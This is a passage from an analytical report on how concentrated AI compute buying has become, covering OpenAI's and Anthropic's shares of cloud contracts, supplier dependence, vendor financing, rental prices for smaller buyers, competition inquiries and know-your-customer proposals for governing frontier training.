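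The big clouds' backlogs, which include smaller customers, totaled $2 trillion in May 2026, and the two labs made up about half of that. The backlogs also include business unrelated to AI, so the labs' share of AI compute is higher. If a fifth of the other customers' $1 trillion was for AI compute missing from AIStockWire's tally, adding it would put the labs' share at 79% and the HHI at about 3,170, which is still very concentrated.

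The tally uses the contracts' face values, so it gives $100 billion over ten years the same weight as $100 billion over three, although the shorter contract buys far more compute each year. Anthropic's total also includes some upper limits. Replacing that total with the $276.2 billion minimum that Sean reports for its three big cloud contracts would cut the two labs' combined share to 86% but raise the HHI to about 4,490, because OpenAI would then be much larger than Anthropic. This isn't a fair correction, since OpenAI hasn't published its own minimums.

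If we counted only the contracts that AIStockWire marks as non-cancelable, the HHI would be 10,000, but only because Anthropic has published its cancellation terms and OpenAI has not.

Measuring contracts in gigawatts changes the ranking again. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 26 GW for OpenAI and 6 GW for Anthropic in July, although the two are almost equal in dollars. OpenAI's 26 GW comes from partnerships with the chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and much of it is for hardware that was not yet installed. Anthropic's total leaves out many of its Trainium and TPU commitments because the companies disclosed them only partly in gigawatts. A separate count mentioned earlier gave Anthropic at least 14.8 GW.

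Some of the smaller buyers may also be renting less compute than their contracts suggest. For example, ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia was probably not running by October. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* removed the cluster from its charts after the cloud company, Aolani, said in September that 22,000 new GPUs in early 2027 would bring its total to just over 48,000. That implies Aolani had about 26,000 GPUs of all kinds, so ByteDance was probably renting less in Malaysia than planned.

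### How much compute is there in the world?

The share of all working compute covers every kind of user, but it is imprecise because the total at the end of 2025 could be between 12 million and 16 million H100e, depending on how long chips take to install.

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the two labs' share at 15% to 20%. Its September estimates imply a share of 18% using the larger total or 24% using the smaller one. Including the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers could raise these shares to 21% and 28%.

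The labs' measured share of compute also depends on the unit. H100e measures peak 8-bit operations, but newer chips have improved faster at running AI agents than at those operations. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. If the labs have a disproportionate share of the newer chips, H100e understates their share of the world's capacity to serve users.

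The figures above are inconsistent with the claim in Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over 70% of all AI GPU capacity and revenue. Even if only 12 million H100 equivalents were running, 70% would be 8.4 million, almost three times Epoch AI's estimate for the two labs combined. Excluding TPUs and Trainium chips wouldn't close the gap, because Anthropic relied heavily on them and its total would fall too. Zitron's figure is closer to the labs' share of signed contracts.

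The most direct measure would be OpenAI and Anthropic's share of all rented AI compute. Nobody has published that total, but chip counts give a lower limit for the share. At the end of 2025, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI's parent were running nearly 4 million H100e of their own companies' chips. If 16 million H100e were running worldwide, at most about 12 million could have been rented, and OpenAI and Anthropic had 24% of that. Their actual share must have been higher than 24%, because Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese companies also kept some chips for themselves.

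### Suppliers can diversify while buyers concentrate

A cloud company can become less dependent on its largest customer even as that customer's share of all compute purchases grows. Suppose four clouds make up the market, and each sells $100 billion of compute a year. If one lab buys $80 billion from the first cloud and nothing from the others, it provides 80% of that cloud's revenue but makes 20% of all purchases. If the lab later buys $40 billion from each cloud and each cloud's sales stay the same, it provides 40% of the first cloud's revenue and makes 40% of all purchases.

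Something similar has happened since OpenAI began using suppliers other than Microsoft. CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 67% a year earlier, but that customer was probably OpenAI. CoreWeave's falling dependence on one customer is therefore not evidence that compute buying as a whole is becoming less concentrated.

Suppliers that win the biggest contracts can also become more dependent on those customers. The Decoder reports that one deal with Anthropic made up more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog in the spring of 2026.

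In AIStockWire's tally, buyers are more concentrated than suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts by value, while the three largest suppliers, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, account for 54%.

Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. The five largest US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They still control far more compute than the five frontier labs, which used only 38% to 51% of what was running. The chips are concentrated geographically as well. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

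### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the world's stock of AI compute in 2025.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 5.7 times |
| World | about 5.3 million H100e | about 16 million H100e | 3 times |
| OpenAI's share | 7% | 11% | |
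| Combined share | 11% | 18% | |

The 2024 world figure assumes that working compute tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates the total stock of chips did. If only 12 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, the combined share would rise from 15% to 24%, the same growth from a higher starting point.

OpenAI's share of the world's compute rose by about half. The growth in Anthropic's share is less certain, because the estimates of its compute are less reliable.

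While the leading labs gained on everyone else, they also became more equal. Among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs with estimates for both years discussed so far, the HHI fell from about 3,580 to 3,410. The change is clearer in signed contracts, where the market for large deals went from one dominant buyer to two. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's contracts were worth only about a sixth as much as OpenAI's. Even if all other buyers had already signed the $168 billion that AIStockWire now credits to them, the HHI for contracts would have been about 5,000, compared with 4,030 in November 2026.

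The labs' share probably rose again in 2026. In You's estimates, Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has roughly tripled. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the labs pay rent and the hyperscalers buy equipment. Rental prices also rose in 2026, so the labs' compute grew less than their spending.

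OpenAI and Anthropic will together have roughly 21% to 30% of the world's working compute at the end of 2026 if capacity forecasts are right. This assumes that the two companies have 10 million to 12 million H100e between them, and that the world total has grown from 16 million to between 40 million and 48 million. There is no detailed estimate yet to confirm this.

Some of the compute behind this shift came from other labs. Anthropic and Google now rent at least 820,000 H100e from SpaceX. According to the State of AI Report, Elon Musk said in September that SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus had 550,000 Blackwell chips. Together with Colossus 1, that is about 1.67 million H100e, which would have left SpaceX roughly 850,000 at the two campuses for its own lab and smaller customers. That is about 1.4 times what its lab had in December 2025, while OpenAI was on course to triple its compute.

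### Could two companies use most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the two labs' share could grow. If they had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five.

The last column of this table shows how much of each year's new compute the labs would need. If the world starts with 100 units, it adds 200 in the first year. The labs go from 20 units to 80, so they take 60 of the 200, or 30%. The figures for later years are calculated the same way.

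| Year | Labs' share of all compute at year's end | Labs' share of compute added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In 2025 the two labs took about 22% of the compute added. By the fifth year, they would be taking almost every new AI chip in the world, unless they also took over chips that other companies were already using. Chip production would therefore limit the labs well before they reached 80% of the total, and they could not keep quadrupling in a sixth year unless production sped up.

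The timing depends heavily on how fast the world's stock of AI compute grows. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, labs that quadruple their compute every year would need about seven years to go from 20% to 80% of the world's stock.

But the stock may not keep growing so fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the amount of compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to the same rate, because new chips will make up most of it. Labs that still quadrupled their compute each year would reach 80% of the stock in about three years, but they would have to take a larger share of production from the start.

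### What could stop the labs' share from growing

The main obstacle is cost. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and says this spending already takes up most of the leading hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling the total every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even as chips deliver more compute per dollar. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

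OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown before then. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, for which Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. Blockport reports a target of 30 GW by 2030. Growing from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW two or three years later would mean an increase of 36% to 58% a year, compared with a tripling in both 2024 and 2025. If compute per watt keeps improving as quickly as it did in those years, OpenAI's compute would roughly double each year. Its share would still rise if global compute grew more slowly than that.

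Investors may also become less willing to pay for the expansion. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, weeks after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The two figures reportedly differed in how they counted sales through cloud partners, so the gap did not mean that OpenAI had lost customers. AI shares fell further in November.

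Lower share prices make it harder for cloud companies to finance data centers, which could delay capacity that the labs have ordered. The effect on the labs' share of buying is less clear, because smaller buyers might have to cut back first and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its IPO during the same autumn. A downturn could therefore slow the growth of compute everywhere and still make buying more concentrated.

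Demand for open-weight models threatens the labs' share more directly, because other companies can run these models themselves on chips they own or rent. Epoch AI wrote in May that this demand might be surging and that open-weight models were not far behind the best closed models in quality. Google and Meta also have the money and chips to expand their own labs.

The labs can't easily take over compute that others are using, since much of it is under long-term contract. Competition for the rest is intense. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to process them. This could favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which have enough revenue and funding to outbid most other renters, but it would also raise their costs. Epoch AI considers the two labs the most likely cause of a roughly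 30% rise in GPU rental prices in the first months of 2026.

### What forecasters expected

The best-known earlier forecast comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. A supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected how much compute the leading company would use, assuming for illustration that it would be OpenAI.

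| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million H100e |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | about 9% |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion (plan) |
| xAI's own chips, end of 2025 | about 1.5 million H100e | less than 0.6 million H100e |

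The later estimate of OpenAI's share is a share of the 20 million H100e that companies had bought, running or not, because that total is closest to what Dean was forecasting. OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the working chips.

Dean was very accurate about the leading company and the world total, at least for the first year. He was wrong about xAI, which he expected to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 and to have 12% of the world's total by the end of 2027. He also expected xAI to use all the compute it owned, but its parent company has rented much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

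Dean forecast that OpenAI would use 20% of the world's compute and Anthropic 11% at the end of 2027, up from 5% and 4% at the end of 2024. If their combined share grew from 9% to 31% at a constant yearly rate, it would have been about 14% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates put their share at 15% of all chips sold, so the two labs were slightly ahead of that path.

Reaching 20% will be harder for OpenAI. Dean expected a world stock of 100 million H100e by then, so OpenAI would need 20 million, over 11 times what it had at the end of 2025. Its planned 12 GW of power could be enough if its chips are very efficient. That would run about 22 million H100e at the 550 watts per H100e that Dean projected for new chips in 2027, but only about 14 million with today's GB200s. OpenAI's fleet will contain several generations of chips, so it could reach 12 GW and still fall short of Dean's forecast.

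Dean also expected the leading company to begin building its own data centers in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI has announced one campus it is developing itself, but that campus isn't due to receive its first power until 2028. If OpenAI does reach 20% of the world's compute in 2027, it will be renting most of that compute.

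## Who has the bargaining power?

In late 2026 suppliers had more bargaining power than buyers who needed compute within months. CoreWeave charged about $40 million per megawatt-year (one megawatt of capacity for one year) on three- to six-month contracts, while companies with five-year contracts paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic can make long commitments, and many of their suppliers now depend on them. But Anthropic paid short-term prices when it ran out of compute, and most smaller buyers can't commit to five years of payments.

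### How much suppliers depend on OpenAI

Microsoft is becoming more dependent on OpenAI for revenue. In the fiscal year to June 2026, OpenAI brought it $24.1 billion, about 7% of its total revenue, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That figure includes revenue-sharing payments as well as payments for compute. In the following quarter, to September 30, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11% of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

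Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. At that share, all other customers brought in only about $10 billion in the fiscal year.

Microsoft's backlog also depends heavily on OpenAI. When an analyst asked about OpenAI's 45% share in January 2026, Microsoft executives replied that the other 55% came from a wide range of customers and had grown 28% in a year, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call.

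Growth figures that Microsoft (2026) reported in July imply that OpenAI made up at least 32% of the company's backlog. The total had risen 84% in a year, from about $368 billion to $678 billion. Without OpenAI, it had risen 25%. Even if none of the earlier $368 billion was OpenAI's, the other customers' part could have grown to no more than about $461 billion, which leaves at least $217 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's share was probably below January's 45%, because customers other than frontier labs provided all the growth in the latest quarter.

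Cape Fear Advisors reports that Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, which would be 45% of the backlog if Oracle counts the whole contract and has delivered little of it so far.

| Supplier | Latest backlog | OpenAI's estimated share | Backlog compared with last full year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 32–45% (June) | 2 times |
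| Oracle | $664 billion | about 45% | 10 times |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | up to 17% | 26 times |

Microsoft's total comes from its *FY27 Q1* results, and CoreWeave's comes from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). CoreWeave's true share is probably below 17%, because that figure is based on the assumption that none of OpenAI's announced contracts has been delivered yet.

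Oracle depends on OpenAI far more than Microsoft does, even though OpenAI may account for similar shares of their backlogs. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages about $60 billion a year, and Oracle's total revenue in its last fiscal year was $67.4 billion. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would lose that expected revenue and still have to repay the money it raised to build the capacity. Microsoft would lose about a tenth of its revenue, and it made $45.9 billion in operating profit in the latest quarter.

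Some smaller suppliers are more exposed than Oracle. Nscale had $103.4 billion of signed contracts at the end of August, more than 3,000 times its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic and Microsoft accounted for about 85% of that. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, reported a backlog of $439 billion and revenue of $213.5 million. It expected only about $1 billion of the backlog to become revenue within two years. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, such ratios are normal for a company that has signed contracts but not yet built the capacity, and they don't predict whether the customers will pay.

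Investors appear worried about this dependence. CoreWeave's and Oracle's shares fell after the October 8 report on OpenAI's revenue, as did those of the chip makers Broadcom (5%), AMD (5%) and Nvidia (3%). Cape Fear Advisors searched these companies' filings for that day and the next and found no mention of OpenAI. The timing alone doesn't prove that the report caused the falls, and other news may have contributed.

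OpenAI has some leverage over a supplier that depends on its business, even under a contract OpenAI can't cancel. If OpenAI asked to pay later or take less capacity, a supplier with large debts might agree because losing the customer would be worse. But this leverage is weak while compute is scarce, because the supplier could rent the same chips to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. It would be strongest in a slump, when OpenAI would also be most likely to ask for such changes.

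Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has played down the value of such customers. In October he contrasted ordinary business customers with "four customers who buy a lot of capacity", and said of relying on the latter, "that's not a business" (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He added that Microsoft would still take large deals if the price was right. Microsoft can be selective because nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the last fiscal year came from customers other than frontier labs, whereas Oracle has much less room to be selective.

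### Suppliers that are also rivals, shareholders and customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic and also compete with it. Anthropic's IPO filing warned that they could put their own needs first. Forlini reports that the three companies also own shares in Anthropic and buy Claude for themselves or their customers.

Suppose Google had only enough new TPUs for either a large Gemini training run or a delivery it owed to Anthropic, and chose Gemini. Anthropic would not have to pay for the capacity it didn't receive, and could end the contract if the failure was serious and Google didn't fix it. But it would still have to replace the missing chips at short notice, when they cost at least twice as much, or delay its own training.

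Companies about to sell shares have a legal reason to list every serious risk, so the filing's warning isn't evidence that any of the three has done this. The suppliers also have good reasons to deliver. Anthropic accounts for so much of Google's cloud backlog that Google could lose a great deal of business if it became known for favouring its own lab.

Their shares in Anthropic give them another reason. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in one quarter. Google's agreements allow it to own up to 14.99% of the company and Amazon up to 12%, although each can waive its own limit. But a shareholder with 12% loses only 12 cents for each dollar that Anthropic loses in value, so a supplier could still gain overall if Anthropic's difficulties helped its own AI products enough.

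The cloud companies also have bargaining power as customers of the AI labs. Microsoft builds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into its products, but it is making them easier to replace. It told investors in July that its own coding model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel, at a much lower cost. By October, 90% of queries to its Copilot assistant used a mode that picks a model for each task, Millward reports. If Microsoft can send routine work to its own models, OpenAI and Anthropic have less room to raise their prices.

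Microsoft can't simply drop the labs' models, though. The number of its customers building with models from several providers grew fivefold in the first seven months of 2026, and a cloud without Claude or GPT would be less attractive to them.

### How Google, Amazon and Broadcom finance Anthropic

Three of Anthropic's suppliers have offered the company up to $77 billion in further financing: $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Zinner describes the terms in the October filing.

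Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. To get it, Anthropic has to meet conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies and targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic says it has exceeded such revenue targets in the past, but Google can postpone the money tied to them. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by June 30.

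The remaining $20 billion in financing could also shrink by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the IPO. Anthropic could then have received that part of the money sooner, through the share sale.

Amazon's financing depends more directly on how much compute Anthropic uses. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares under an agreement signed in April, and promised up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion. The sequence for each instalment is:

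1. Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon.
2. Amazon makes $5 billion available.
3. Anthropic draws the money and, now that it is a public company, gives Amazon shares in return.
4. If the new shares would take Amazon above its 12% limit, the excess stays as an interest-free loan.

Amazon has $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic that it could not convert into shares because of the limit. When these fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct them from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion then, it could keep that money and collect the other $4.2 billion in cash. This makes the loans safer for Amazon, because it could recover part of them even if Anthropic was short of cash.

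Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom, which also lends it some of the money to pay the rent. The $42 billion in lending would cover between a quarter and a third of the payments, depending on which published total for the leases is right. Anthropic can start using the equipment while delaying part of the cost, but it must repay the debt even if the equipment earns less than expected.

### Is this circular, or ordinary vendor finance?

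Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as revenue. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* makes this argument about Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and has helped fund it. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money on compute from that company. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors may then value both companies more highly, which makes it easier to raise money for the next deal.

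The defence of such financing is that suppliers in many industries help customers pay for expensive equipment. Cape Fear Advisors note that companies take stakes in customers, guarantee leases and pay suppliers in advance wherever an industry needs capital long before it earns revenue. A supplier may also be a better lender than a bank, because it knows the equipment and can rent it to someone else if the customer fails.

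Ordinary vendor finance can still go badly wrong. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecom companies in the late 1990s and lost money when many of them failed. It could not recover much by reselling the equipment, because the whole industry was cutting back.

One way to judge how circular these arrangements are is to compare the money a supplier puts into a lab with what the lab has agreed to spend with that supplier. Google's $10 billion investment and $20 billion of further financing equal about 25% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Amazon's $5 billion investment and $15 billion of further financing equal about 18% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. The proportion is higher for OpenAI, in which Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion, or 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon.

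So most of the money for these contracts must come from elsewhere. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its IPO raised more than the three suppliers' financing combined. The criticism applies better to OpenAI, which expects to spend far more cash from 2026 to 2030 than it brings in. OpenAI will need investors to cover that gap, and its suppliers are among the most likely to invest because they have the most to lose if it stops buying.

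Some supplier credit is routine, since large companies commonly pay each other two or three months after using a service. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Prior. That was about three months of Microsoft's average revenue from OpenAI that year, and probably less than three months at the faster rate OpenAI was spending by then.

The greater concern is that one customer's failure could hurt a supplier in several ways at once. If Anthropic ran into serious trouble, Google could lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake in Anthropic. According to measuredai, Google has also guaranteed the leases at all five US sites of Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's data center partners. Nvidia has similar ties to CoreWeave. It sells the company chips, bought $2 billion of its shares in January 2026, and has committed to buy $6.3 billion of its cloud services through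 2032.

The Bank of England raised this problem in its Financial Stability Report in late November 2026. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress more likely to spread, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to sell over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank said share prices still looked high on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits that investors expected. Its concern is how the deals would behave together in a downturn, so it could be right even if each deal is sensible vendor finance.

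### What buyers pay for short and long contracts

Cape Fear Advisors collected prices from suppliers' filings and presentations, along with estimates by the bank HSBC. The firm calculated the five-year prices from the value and size of each contract.

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt-year | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | CoreWeave's short-term contracts, third quarter of 2026 |
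| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google |
| 3 years | over $20 million | IREN's recent contracts |
| 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | Nvidia with IREN |
| 5 years or more | $13.45 million | Nscale's average |
| 5 years | $9.7 million | Microsoft with IREN |

At CoreWeave's short-term rate, 100 megawatts would cost $4 billion for a year. At the rate Microsoft pays IREN, the same capacity would cost $4.85 billion for five years. A company that can commit to five years could, in principle, get four more years for about 20% more.

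Few companies could get Microsoft's price today. Microsoft signed with IREN in 2025, before CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July 2026. The contracts also differ in the chips they cover and the customers' credit ratings. In at least one exception to the pattern, CoreWeave renewed a three-year contract for older A100 chips at about the price it usually charges for a one-year contract.

The suppliers also measure power differently. The three-year and five-year prices are mostly for IT power, but CoreWeave doesn't say which measure it uses. If its $40 million is per megawatt of total facility power, its price per megawatt of IT power would be even higher. So the gap between CoreWeave's short-term price and the five-year prices is real, but we can't say how much of it comes from contract length alone.

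Suppliers accept lower prices on long contracts partly because a reliable customer makes it cheaper to borrow. IREN pays a little over 7% on the debt for its Microsoft contract and 9% on debt for customers without an investment-grade credit rating. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is about $19 million a year. measuredai reports that CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion at about 5.9% in March 2026, backed by its Meta contract. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded more than 16% in November.

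Microsoft has used this advantage to get a very good price. Over five years it will pay IREN about $48 million per megawatt, while IREN's data center and chips cost $43 million to $45 million per megawatt before electricity, staff and interest. IREN can probably make a profit only if the site and chips keep earning money after the contract ends. HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt each year from their own customers, nearly twice what Microsoft pays IREN. This suggests that a hyperscaler can profit by renting in bulk and selling to smaller customers, though the estimate averages many kinds of cloud service and so doesn't show Microsoft's profit on IREN's chips.

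Customers with weaker credit also have to pay more in advance. IREN's recent contracts require prepayments of 45% to 55% of the cost of the GPUs, compared with about a third for Microsoft. Dina reports that CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Suppliers would find it hard to ask for so much up front if customers had plenty of alternatives.

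Anthropic has signed long contracts for compute in later years and expensive short-term contracts to cover its needs until then. Its ability to sign large contracts gives it bargaining power over capacity for 2028, but much less over chips it needs next month.

### Are startups and academics being squeezed out?

Smaller buyers are paying more for the same chips. The SemiAnalysis index of one-year H100 rentals rose 36% between May 2025 and May 2026, from about $1.95 to $2.65 an hour. At those prices, a startup's annual bill for 1,000 chips would have risen from about $17.1 million to $23.2 million, and a university group with $1 million could have rented only 43 chips for a year, down from 58.

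The increase in the H100's rental price is unusual because the chip came out in 2022 and newer chips do much more work per watt. But the increase only partly reversed an earlier drop from about $3 an hour in 2023, so small buyers were still paying less per H100 in May 2026 than three years before.

The index also covers only buyers who can commit for a year. A research group that needs several hundred connected chips for two months has fewer choices. Suppliers have good reason to favour large customers that sign for years, because those contracts help them borrow.

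Lambda's history fits this pattern. It spent its first decade selling GPU computers and cloud access to researchers, according to measuredai. It has since signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft and a $34.9 billion one with Anthropic, and it plans a site in Kansas City with more than 10,000 Blackwell chips for a single customer. Most of its expansion appears to be for much larger buyers, though it may not be serving fewer researchers than before.

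Startups with enough money can still get compute. Reflection AI signed a contract with Nebius worth more than $1 billion in July 2026, a month after its deal with SpaceX. Building a data center to avoid the rental market is harder. Poolside, another AI startup, planned a 2 GW campus in Texas with CoreWeave as the main tenant, but CoreWeave withdrew after Poolside missed a deadline to get its first cluster running.

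The compute available to companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic has also grown. If the world had 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, these companies were using about 13 million, up from 4.7 million a year earlier. Much of that growth went to Google, Meta and other large companies, so smaller users may have gained far less.

Startups and academics are therefore paying higher prices, and probably find it harder to get large clusters at short notice. There is much less evidence that they are being shut out altogether. Academics are probably affected most, because grants don't usually rise with rental prices. To measure the effect, we would need to know how many chips universities and small companies rented each year, and what they gave up when prices rose.

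### What competition authorities have examined

A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had gained rights such as a share of revenue, some control over the labs' decisions and, in some cases, exclusivity. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds. The report warned that these terms could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. It was a study, so it did not find that anyone had broken the law or require any company to change its contracts.

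Parts of the report are now out of date. OpenAI has since ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, and both it and Anthropic now rent from many more suppliers. But Anthropic's own filing, almost two years later, included a similar warning about sensitive information, and Amazon's newest financing still depends on Anthropic using more of Amazon's compute.

In Britain, an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the UK market, and customers faced fees and technical obstacles when moving to another cloud. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how they treat customers.

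In November 2025, the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest digital platforms behave. It aimed to finish both within 12 months. A third investigation was to examine whether the law's existing rules suit cloud services.

The British and European inquiries cover cloud computing in general and focus mainly on suppliers' power over their customers. Lower switching costs could help a startup leave Amazon or Microsoft, but they would not increase the supply of chips it could rent elsewhere. The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could reduce other developers' access to compute, which is closer to the problem small buyers face.

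## Does concentrated buying make frontier training easier to see and govern?

Concentrated buying makes it easier for governments to see which companies can train frontier models, but it helps much less with seeing what those companies train, because a lab can now produce a leading model with a small part of its compute. Cloud companies could tell governments a good deal about their customers, but the main US and EU laws on frontier AI require developers to report on themselves.

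### The case for working through cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar know-your-customer (KYC) rules for companies that rent out very large amounts of AI compute. A supplier would verify each large customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns the customer, ask what the compute is for and keep records. It would also report to the government any customer that fit a high-risk profile, for example by asking for far more compute than the leading models of the day needed.

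These duties would apply above a compute threshold, a set number of operations. Suppliers bill by the chip-hour, so they can track a customer's running total. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

They also saw an advantage over export controls. The United States can't take back a chip after a company has shipped it abroad, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

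*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records, they would protect models from theft, check what developers told regulators and, in some cases, enforce rules by withdrawing compute. At the time, governments relied heavily on what AI developers chose to report about themselves, and cloud companies' records would help governments check those reports.

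The argument depends on four claims: frontier training needs very large compute, few suppliers rent out that much, those suppliers can tell what their customers use it for, and governments can make them report it. The first two were easier to defend when these papers came out than they are now.

### Does frontier training still need very large compute?

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a threshold at the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and expected it to cover only a handful of models. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than was used to train the largest models of the time.

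We can work out how much compute that is. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that speed, or about 792 trillion:

10²⁶ ÷ 792 trillion ≈ 126 billion seconds ≈ 1.46 million days

The work would take one H100 1.46 million days. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so its whole fleet could have done it in about 20 hours.

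The table applies the same calculation to a smaller run and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On December 2, 2026, Our World in Data put Astra's training at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model. The costs assume a rental price of $1.95 per H100e-hour.

| Training operations | Time on OpenAI's end-2025 fleet | Compute needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2 hours | 1,600 H100e | $7 million |
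| 10²⁶ | 20 hours | 16,000 H100e | $68 million |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra) | 8 days | 153,000 H100e | $640 million |

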